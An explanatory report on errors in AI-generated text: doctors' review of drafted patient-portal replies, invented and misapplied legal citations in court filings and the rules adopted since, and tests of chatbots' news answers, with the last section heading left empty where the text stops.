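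When a patient sends a message, the software passes it to a language model with some details from the patient's record, and the model drafts a reply. The doctor either edits this draft or writes a reply from scratch, then sends it. Usually nobody else reads the reply before the patient does, so safety depends on how many of the draft's errors the doctor catches.

### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

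Joshua Biro and colleagues tested how doctors review drafted replies in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained planted errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

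Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors or corrected it inadequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five caught the ketoacidosis, probably the most dangerous of the four. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts. One doctor dealt with all four errors.

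Between 35% and 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. For every error, then, at least four doctors edited the draft but did not fix it. A hospital that assumes an edited draft has been checked would therefore overestimate how well its doctors review. It would also learn little by asking them, since 75% of the doctors called the drafts safe to use and 90% said they trusted them.

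Twenty doctors and four errors are too few to give a reliable miss rate, and different errors might have been easier or harder to spot. The researchers chose how many drafts would be faulty, so the simulation can't show how often real drafts are. Doctors may also read less carefully when the patient is fictitious, or more carefully when they know researchers will look at their replies. All 20 worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many of them might have made the same mistakes, such as giving the outdated vaccine advice, without a model.

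### How many errors reach the patient

The share of replies sent with an error is the share of drafts that contain one multiplied by the share of those errors that doctors miss. In the simulation, 4 of 18 drafts (22.2%) contained an error and doctors missed 66.6% of the errors, so about 14.8% of replies were sent with one. The table compares this with the result for a hypothetical model that makes an error in 5% of drafts.

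| | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Share missed | Errors sent per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation | 222 | 66.6% | 148 |
| More accurate model, same doctors | 50 | 66.6% | 33 |
| More accurate model, less attentive doctors | 50 | 90% | 45 |

The less attentive doctors let through about a third more errors than they would have had they stayed as careful, but patients are still far better off than in the simulation. Doctors who already miss two thirds of errors can't get much worse. Even if they stopped reading the drafts, fewer errors would reach patients as long as the new model made over a third fewer.

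Where doctors catch most faulty drafts, a more accurate model can increase the number that reach patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and doctors miss 20% of them, so 20 reach patients. If a new model halves the number of faulty drafts to 50, but doctors come to trust it and miss half of them, 25 reach patients. A hospital that changes its model therefore needs to measure again how many faulty drafts doctors miss, as well as how many the model produces.

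Drafts may also become less likely to raise doctors' suspicions without becoming much more correct. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from a hospital's own systems with those from Epic, which sells medical record software. On 51 messages, clinicians preferred the hospital's drafts mainly because they were more complete and empathetic, while the differences in correctness were smaller.

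The calculation counts a misspelled medicine and a missed case of ketoacidosis as one error each. The closest figure for the worst errors comes from a study of 100 made-up messages from cancer patients, included in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). About 7% of GPT-4's drafts in that study carried a risk of severe harm or death. If doctors missed two thirds of those as well, nearly 5 in every 100 replies would carry that risk. Doctors may be more alert to dangerous errors than to trivial ones, but Biro's ketoacidosis result gives little reason to count on it.

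### What the drafts get wrong

For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Dartmouth College collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians to study how a model's drafts differ from what clinicians write. They used about 144,000 of these conversations as training data. The results come from three test sets totaling 700 messages, and no draft was sent to a patient.

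| Share of replies that contain... | Clinicians | Small models without special training |
|---|---|---|
| questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| a medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| a treatment plan | 19% | 82% |
| empathy | 85% | 94% |

The models' drafts gave explanations and advice where clinicians would first have asked a question. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The model's draft suggested that the drug might require some changes to her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

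The gap may be narrower in ordinary practice. For two of the three test sets, Seegmiller and colleagues paid clinicians to write ideal replies and gave them a list of such elements as a guide. Busy doctors probably ask fewer questions. Training can also partly close the gap. After the researchers trained the small models to include these elements, 29% of the models' drafts included questions about symptoms.

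The researchers estimated how much editing a draft would need by counting the sentences a clinician would have to add or remove to match their own reply. The best commercial set-up, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions listing the elements of a good reply, would have cut the editing by 26%. Using another clinician's reply as the draft would have cut it by 24%, so much of what a doctor would change in a draft is a matter of judgment or style rather than correcting errors.

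Burdick, a co-author, thinks a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may spend more time on it than on writing a reply from scratch. He guesses that drafts become substantially useful when doctors edit less than 30%. Even the best set-up needs far more editing than that. However, the researchers didn't measure anyone's time, and Burdick's colleagues say drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

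The estimate also assumes that doctors edit a draft until it matches what they would have written without it, but the doctors in Biro's study edited far less than that. A doctor can save time by accepting a plausible draft. In the nausea case, doing so would have meant sending the advice about diet without the question about pregnancy.

### What live use shows

In practice, doctors don't use most drafts. Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, seven of them in live use. In the pilots that reported usage, clinicians used no more than 20% of drafts on average, although one pilot reached 36% in a later phase that included nurses. The review found no strong evidence that drafts saved time. Every study that compared lengths found the model's replies considerably longer than people's, and in one pilot doctors spent more time reading. Even so, clinicians reported less exhaustion and a lighter mental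 load. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of drafted replies and found much the same. Clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts they used.

Reading a draft takes time even when nobody uses it. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that software at a large health system in New York drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. Staff who started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds to respond, compared with 355 for those who wrote from scratch. But the time staff spent reading and rejecting drafts often cancelled out this saving, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

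At Columbia University's medical centre, clinicians replied 29.5% faster when they used the draft, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after the centre introduced the tool (TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout*). This could happen if clinicians use drafts mostly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

When clinicians ignore a draft, its errors don't reach the patient. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used a model to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics. It found 0.69 errors per draft among those that clinicians discarded and 0.27 among the 132 they used. Clinicians had mostly avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name. The used drafts contained 36 errors, or about 23 for every 1,000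 drafts the model checked. If clinicians missed two thirds of these while editing, about 15 per 1,000 would have reached patients, a tenth of the figure from Biro's simulation. The comparison is rough, because the model that counted the errors was often wrong, but it suggests that low uptake is an important safeguard, which hospitals would weaken by pressing doctors to use more drafts.

### Why a careful doctor misses an error

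Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The doctors in Biro's study had similar reason to trust the model, since 14 of the 18 drafts they reviewed were sound. Biro and colleagues suggest that this made the doctors less vigilant, and that overworked doctors welcome any relief.

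The bias isn't inevitable. Clinicians at Penda often disregarded sound advice, perhaps because keeping their own plan took no effort, whereas a doctor given a draft has to work to disagree with it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which the notes of doctors who had a model's help were indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. But those doctors were seeing their patients in person, while a doctor answering a portal message may have only the message, the record and the draft.

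Omissions are probably harder to catch than false statements, which a doctor can check against the patient's record or a guideline. Everything in the draft about stomach viruses may have been true. To notice what was missing, the doctor had to work out independently what could be wrong with the child, which is the work the draft was supposed to save.

Models also seem to omit information more often than they invent it. Lee, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, examined 201 drafts written by GPT-3.5, an older model, at Ohio State University. Fifty-six replies to general messages handled information badly. Of these, 34 did not address what the patient wanted to know and 11 were wrong. A study of clinical notes written by newer models, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, found an omission rate of 3.45%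 and a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

Direct evidence that doctors overlook omissions more often than errors they can see in the text is weaker. In Biro's simulation, at least 13 of the 20 doctors also failed to fix the misspelled medicine and the outdated vaccine advice, which were both visible in the drafts. Chen and colleagues found that missed emergencies and missing advice on when to seek help made up a slightly larger share of the errors in used drafts than in discarded ones, but the used drafts had so few errors that the difference is only one or two cases.

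### Making review more effective

TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages* reports that nearly all of the 40 patients whom researchers interviewed insisted that a clinician review these replies. The researchers advise hospitals to use software that blocks unreviewed drafts. Such software can confirm that a doctor opened the draft and clicked a button, but the doctors in Biro's study who sent faulty drafts unedited would have passed that check.

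A hospital would learn more by planting errors in a few of the drafts doctors ordinarily review, stopping those drafts from reaching patients and counting how many the doctors corrected. With one planted error per 100 messages, a doctor who receives 500 messages a week would see 30 in six weeks. If the doctor missed 20 of them, the true miss rate would probably lie between 49% and 81%, so it makes more sense to pool the results for a clinic than to rank its doctors. Biro's simulation shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it didn't test whether doctors who expect them catch more. Hospitals could start with a test inbox kept separate from live records, like the one in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, although doctors would know they were being tested.

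Another remedy is to highlight each claim in the draft and link it to its source in the record or a guideline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, so links may help. But it also notes that showing a system's reasons doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Links also don't show what the draft leaves out. To address omissions, Seegmiller and colleagues suggest replacing some drafted text with prompts to the doctor. For example, a prompt to ask about other symptoms might have led a doctor to consider pregnancy, and it leaves the doctor no finished answer to accept.

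Doctors could also record their own view before they see the draft. The experiments in *Beyond AI advice* support separate judgments, though they didn't involve patient messages. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance when suggestions appeared while doctors were still forming their ideas, but it doesn't establish that later suggestions would be better. Writing a full reply first would defeat the purpose of a draft. A one-line note, such as "possible ketoacidosis, needs to be seen today", might take ten of the 24 seconds that starting from a draft saved in New York. Doctors could skip the note for messages about appointments and routine refills, where there is little to diagnose.

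The case for limiting doctors' workload rests mostly on common sense and on Biro and colleagues' suspicion that tired doctors check less. None of the live studies tested whether doctors with fewer messages catch more errors. Some of the work is easy to remove. For example, New York's software could have stopped drafting replies to messages that needed none. In Cheng's *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (2026), corrections to clinical interpretation took doctors the longest per message, but scheduling corrections took the most time in total because there were so many. Giving the model accurate appointment information could free time for clinical checks, unless the hospital then gave each doctor more messages.

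A second doctor could review a random sample of replies to estimate the error rate, but this would stop few errors. If a hospital sends 10,000 replies a month and the second doctor reads 200, any particular harmful reply has a 2% chance of being caught, usually after the patient has read it. The second doctor should read the patient's message before the reply, to avoid being swayed by the same draft. The two doctors may still disagree. The two physicians who judged the Ohio State drafts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55 for general messages and 0.59 for clerical ones.

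Software can check every draft before a doctor sees it. Chen and colleagues gave a model five similar past exchanges between patients and clinicians to compare with each draft. On 100 drafts, it identified 59 of the 102 errors that a physician had labelled, compared with 30 without the examples. If it caught the same share of errors in Biro's simulation, and doctors fixed everything it flagged but still missed two thirds of the rest, about 62 errors per 1,000 drafts would reach patients instead of 148. But the model also raised 75 false flags, more than the errors it found. Doctors who learn that most flags are false may start to ignore them, as Penda feared would happen with its red alerts.

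## Courts: invented citations and the checks added since

In July 2025, two American federal judges each withdrew an order that a staff member had prepared with the help of a chatbot. Both orders had gone onto the official record without the usual review, and lawyers for the losing side found errors in them.

### Two orders that skipped review

On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against CorMedix, a biopharmaceutical company. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors in it. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025), chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the errors in a letter asking Neals to explain them. The opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that the cited sources don't contain. It also attributed quotations to earlier court decisions that don't contain them. Neals was ruling on a motion to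 dismiss, and the opinion said other courts had denied such motions when they had granted them. He had the opinion removed the day after the lawyers sent their list and issued a new one in August.

On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that prohibits diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted the state law, made claims the record didn't support and referred to four people who don't appear in the case. The state's Attorney General, acting for the defendants, asked for a correction. Wingate replaced the order three days after issuing it and at first called the mistakes "clerical".

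Both judges gave fuller accounts that October in letters answering Grassley's questions. Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together public documents from the case. Both chambers normally put drafts through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but in each case someone entered an early draft on the docket, the court's official record, before that review. The incidents therefore do not show how many of the errors the reviewers would have caught.

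Judge Neals had already banned his staff from using generative AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. He then put the ban in writing and said he was strengthening his multi-level review, but gave no details. The intern had broken the law school's strict policy as well as the judge's, so a written ban may not stop another intern from doing the same.

Wingate now has a second clerk independently review every draft before he sees it. Staff also print every cited case from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and attach the copies to the final draft. This should catch invented cases, because they can't be printed from Westlaw. But it wouldn't reveal the errors reported in his own order, which concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of a statute. To catch those, the second clerk has to compare the draft with the case file. Neither letter describes a safeguard against docketing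 an unreviewed draft, which is what went wrong both times.

Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view so that nobody would cite them. The clerks' offices kept copies, but the public can still read the orders mainly because litigants had attached them to their filings. Grassley complained that Neals's August opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one, and Neals pointed to a footnote that mentions it.

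Perplexity responded that its tool had been 1.84% inaccurate that day, according to FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say*. The company didn't explain what the percentage measured. If each statement had a 1.84% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, a draft with 40 statements would have a 52% chance of containing at least one error.

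### Four kinds of bad citation

A legal citation tells readers where to find a case. For example, "265 Cal.App.2d 752" refers to page 752 in volume 265 of a series of California appeal decisions. Anyone with a good database can check in seconds whether a case starts there. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool for doing this from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit. Developers can also use the project's software to check every citation in a document against a collection of more than 18 million. A citation that the software can't find may still be real, because no collection is complete, but someone should look into it.

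Invented cases made the problem famous. In 2023 two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for research in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. A copy is therefore useful evidence only if it comes from an independent source, as Wingate's rule requires.

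A false quotation attributes invented words to a real decision. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge in Louisiana found seven quotations in a lawyer's brief that either didn't appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. The lawyer's clerk had caught others in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Someone with the text of a ruling can check whether a quotation is invented by searching the text for it.

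A search can't establish whether a real case supports the claim it is cited for. A ruling also records what each side argued and what a lower court decided, so a sentence that seems to support the claim may describe a position the court rejected. In *Doo v. Packwood*, the case at the address above, a California trial court had refused to enforce an agreement that barred a grocery store from a building. The appeal court reversed that decision, but an AI research tool cited the case as finding the agreement potentially unenforceable. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that even an accurately described ruling may not support a claim if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction, date or stage of proceedings.

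The fourth error is to rely on a case that a later court has overruled. Reading the case won't reveal this, because its text stays the same. Lawyers use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision, but the good ones usually require a paid subscription. A citator can also miss the problem when the overruled case isn't the one cited. Another AI research tool described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching cars, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* is a valid case, but it is the one that overturned *Arturo D.*

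| Error | Looking up the citation | Searching for the quotation | Using a citator | Reading the cited case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| False quotation | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| Real case that doesn't support the claim | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it |
| Overruled case | Misses it | Misses it | Usually finds it | Misses it |

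Grassley listed no invented cases among the errors in the two withdrawn orders. The Senate documents describe false quotations, misreported outcomes and invented facts. *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says instead that both orders contained made-up citations. If the Senate documents are complete, Neals's opinion would have passed a check that its cited cases existed.

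### The publishers' research tools in 2024

To prevent invented citations, legal publishers offered AI tools with retrieval, which search a database of real law before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025) tested such claims on products as they were in spring 2024.

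The researchers, most of them at Stanford, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they couldn't pick questions that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Seventy depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers, and the two sets of grades agreed well, with a kappa of 0.77.

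An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
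| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

In the fourth column, Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, looks as safe as Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often gave no usable answer. All three tools did better than GPT-4 answering without a database.

Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's errors but only 20% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found relevant cases and then misread them, as with *Doo v. Packwood*, and reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations. It also repeated points from overruled cases without citing the cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removed citations its citator had flagged but kept the sentences, which would have made the bad law harder to spot.

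The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's main AI tool. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected that the study still quoted a Thomson Reuters executive's praise for the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters protested, in a statement that infoDOCKET reproduced, that Ask Practical Law AI wasn't meant for researching primary law. These were fair complaints about the comparison, but the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results appeared, and the Westlaw tool then hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

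Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied on Thomson Reuters' blog that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. The company's own tests used typical questions and found the tool about 90% accurate, with two lawyers grading the answers and a third settling disagreements. Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions were deliberately hard and don't estimate the error rate in everyday use. Both results can be right, though Dahn didn't say what counted as an accurate answer. He also argued that lawyers can quickly spot errors from the references, but they have to open the references to do so, and lawyers who use the tool to save hours of reading have a reason not to.

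LexisNexis defended a narrower promise in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, explaining that it guarantees real linked citations, not perfect answers. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could keep that promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

### Tests of newer models

More recent tests mostly measure other tasks, so we can't tell from them whether the publishers' error rates have fallen. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that studies of legal AI appear slowly while the tools change quickly, and that each study covers particular products and tasks. Courts still see errors from specialised tools. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant, and the appeals court warned that tools from trusted suppliers carry the risk too.

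Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each of 5,314 passages from court opinions cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose from five options what that case had decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right answer with a similar-looking decision from another case. Six models that write text chose a wrong decision in 38% to 86% of those passages, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, doing worst.

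When no option was right, Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, still chose one 30% of the time. But when the right answer was there, Jev declined to choose it 26% of the time, compared with less than 8% for each of the other models. Compared with Gemini, Jev made about 130 fewer wrong choices when no option was right, and at least 660 more needless refusals when one was. That may be a good trade for a lawyer, since a needless refusal leads to an extra search, while a wrong citation can end up in court. Gemini's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a second model of Jev's kind agreed.

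These were mostly small, cheap models using little or no extended reasoning, and they had no database to search. With stronger models, some of the errors are now of kinds that no citation check will find. Hicks describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped good arguments from earlier filings. Some also relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.

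### What 2,184 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and 712 that December, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin's page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reported that it listed 2,184 by 10 October.

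The count shows that the problem is widespread and that three years of publicity haven't ended it. It also shows which errors courts are noticing. Later in October, Demir found 2,203 cases in the database, of which 933 (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. A tool that only detected invented citations would have missed those errors.

But the database can't show how often AI gets the law wrong, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. Suppose people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents one year, and courts find bad citations in 1% of them. If people file a million the next year and the share falls to 0.3%, the number of cases triples from 1,000 to 3,000, even though the filings have become more reliable. The database's actual count also roughly tripled between December and October.

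The number of known cases also depends on who checks for them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many errors go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all those they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. As lawyers learn to check their opponents' citations, the count will rise even if the number of errors doesn't. Charlotin includes cases in which a court only implied that someone relied on invented material, and some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

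For the same reason, the database can't be used to rank users or tools. People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted, and lawyers for 587, but this doesn't mean that lawyers are more careful. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, which may only reflect its popularity. In most of the entries involving lawyers, the tool is unknown.

The barrister Matthew Lee knew of two or three British cases in February 2025. By October 2026, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100 entries, some only suspected or disputed. He attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, but warns against treating these shares as error rates.

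### Fines, certificates and guidance

American courts have mostly responded with penalties after the event. The lawyers in *Mata* and their firm had to pay $5,000. Vaquill found 158 American cases involving lawyers in which the court ordered a payment. The median payment, including awards of legal costs, was $3,000. The largest was more than $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that the lawyers had deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims those cases were supposed to support.

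Several courts have tied the penalty to how honest the lawyer was afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian* the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit has told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose its source. Tying penalties to honesty gives lawyers a reason to report their own mistakes, which fines alone might discourage.

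Other courts ask lawyers to vouch for their filings in advance. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Judge Cronan in New York requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI and certify that they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all its cases and decided against it. Under federal rules, anyone who signs a filing already certifies that existing law, or at least a reasonable argument, supports it, so a separate certificate adds little legal duty. It can still help if it tells the signer what to check. Texas has proposed requiring signers to certify that their citations, quotations and descriptions of holdings aren't fabricated. This is more useful than a general promise of accuracy, though a citation to an overruled case could still pass.

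Judges themselves have mainly received advice. The federal courts circulated interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after the two orders came to light. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance warns against delegating decisions to AI, recommends that users independently verify all AI output, and reminds judges that they are accountable for the result. It leaves them to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. The office doesn't systematically track incidents nationally, so it can't easily tell whether the advice works. California, by contrast, requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output.

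British guidance for judges defines hallucinations as incorrect or misleading results, which would include a real case cited for the wrong point. Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* explains that in *Ayinde*, a 2025 judgment on fake citations, the High Court called for leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well as individual responsibility. In both countries, the person who signs a court filing is responsible for it, but in *Ayinde* the High Court also asked what that person's employer and regulator had done to prevent the error.

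A recent British case shows the limits of rules about particular tools. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). People can use generative AI this way without opening a chatbot. Neals acknowledged a similar difficulty when he distinguished drafting with AI from using ordinary research tools that have AI built in. Some judges and law professors oppose bans and think courts have more to gain from learning to use the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). If a rule requires someone to check every citation, whatever its origin, courts don't have to decide what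 counts as AI.

### Do strict rules burden people without lawyers?

A duty to verify every authority is much easier for a law firm to meet than for a tenant fighting an eviction alone. The firm has a citator and people trained to tell a holding from an argument. The tenant may have only a free chatbot, perhaps because a lawyer costs too much. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that these tools have betrayed so many people who depend on them.

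People without lawyers may also get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that they describe their problems in everyday language and may start from a mistaken idea of the law, and that the model may build on that mistake. The evidence for this is limited. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected false premises, but legal experts had written the test questions.

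If courts punish every bad citation, some people with good claims will lose them or be afraid to file. An early 2026 version of Charlotin's database lists cases in which courts struck out filings by people without lawyers. In Montana, a court required one such person to file a paper copy of the source for every authority cited. Wingate now asks his own staff to do nearly the same, but they can use Westlaw to find the sources.

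A fake citation from someone without a lawyer still burdens the other side, who must search for a case that doesn't exist and may be paying a lawyer by the hour or have no lawyer either. It also takes up the judge's time while other people's cases wait. Courts can require that cited cases be real and still consider a person's circumstances when choosing a penalty, as many already do. The same version of the database mostly records warnings for people without lawyers, and in a Florida case the court recommended against sanctions partly because the plaintiff had no lawyer and had tried to correct the errors.

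Courts could divide the work of checking citations more fairly, because the four kinds of error differ in the skill needed to catch them. Anyone who can use a chatbot can probably paste a citation into a free lookup tool, so courts could reasonably expect everyone to confirm that their cases exist. Deciding whether a case supports a claim, or whether a later ruling has weakened it, takes training, so penalties for those errors make more sense for lawyers than for people representing themselves. Courts could also run the lookup on every filing when it arrives and ask the person to explain or remove any case the software can't find. That would cost the court much less than a hearing on sanctions, and the person could correct the mistake before it did any damage.

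People without lawyers are also the least able to catch a court's own mistakes. Grassley pointed out that both faulty orders affected parties with the resources to challenge them, and he feared the truth might never have come out if a litigant had been poor or unrepresented. The Volokh Conspiracy advises litigants to check every adverse ruling for hallucinations, which costs less than an appeal but requires them to know how. Wingate receives printed copies of the cited cases with the final draft. If courts also published a link to each cited case and the page they relied on, someone without a lawyer could at least see whether the case exists and contains the quoted words.

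## News answers: why one test is not enough

The right answer to a question about the news can change overnight, whereas an accurate quotation from a court ruling stays accurate because the ruling's text doesn't change. A chatbot's answer to a news question can change too, because companies replace the models behind their chatbots and the web pages those chatbots search keep changing. A single test can therefore go out of date even if the testers did everything right.

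### 2,709 answers to 30 questions

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the project with the BBC. The questions came from real audiences and included "Is Türkiye in the EU?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists at the broadcasters judged 2,709 answers.

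BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The most common was sourcing, at 31%, which includes citing a page that doesn't support the claim and giving no source at all. 14% of answers gave too little context, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy, often because the information was out of date. In late May, for example, Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April.

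| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |
| All except Gemini | about 34% | about 18% |

Gemini's sourcing raised both averages. It was no less accurate than the others, since all four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. But 42% of its answers linked to no specific page, and 54% included a wrong or unverifiable claim about sources. One answer to the Canadian broadcaster CBC described what "CBC News reports highlight" about the Los Angeles fires, then listed five sources, none from CBC. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

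The test may have encouraged false attributions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and BBC/EBU suspect that Gemini named the broadcaster as its source without using its material. Asking the questions again without that request would show how much of the 72% it caused. People who don't name a preferred source might get fewer false attributions, but they are unlikely to notice the ones they do get. In a survey covered by The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source.

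The choice of questions also affected the results. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers about a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the second would have produced a lower overall rate of problems for the same assistants. The 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, which can't represent all the news people ask about.

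### Did the assistants improve?

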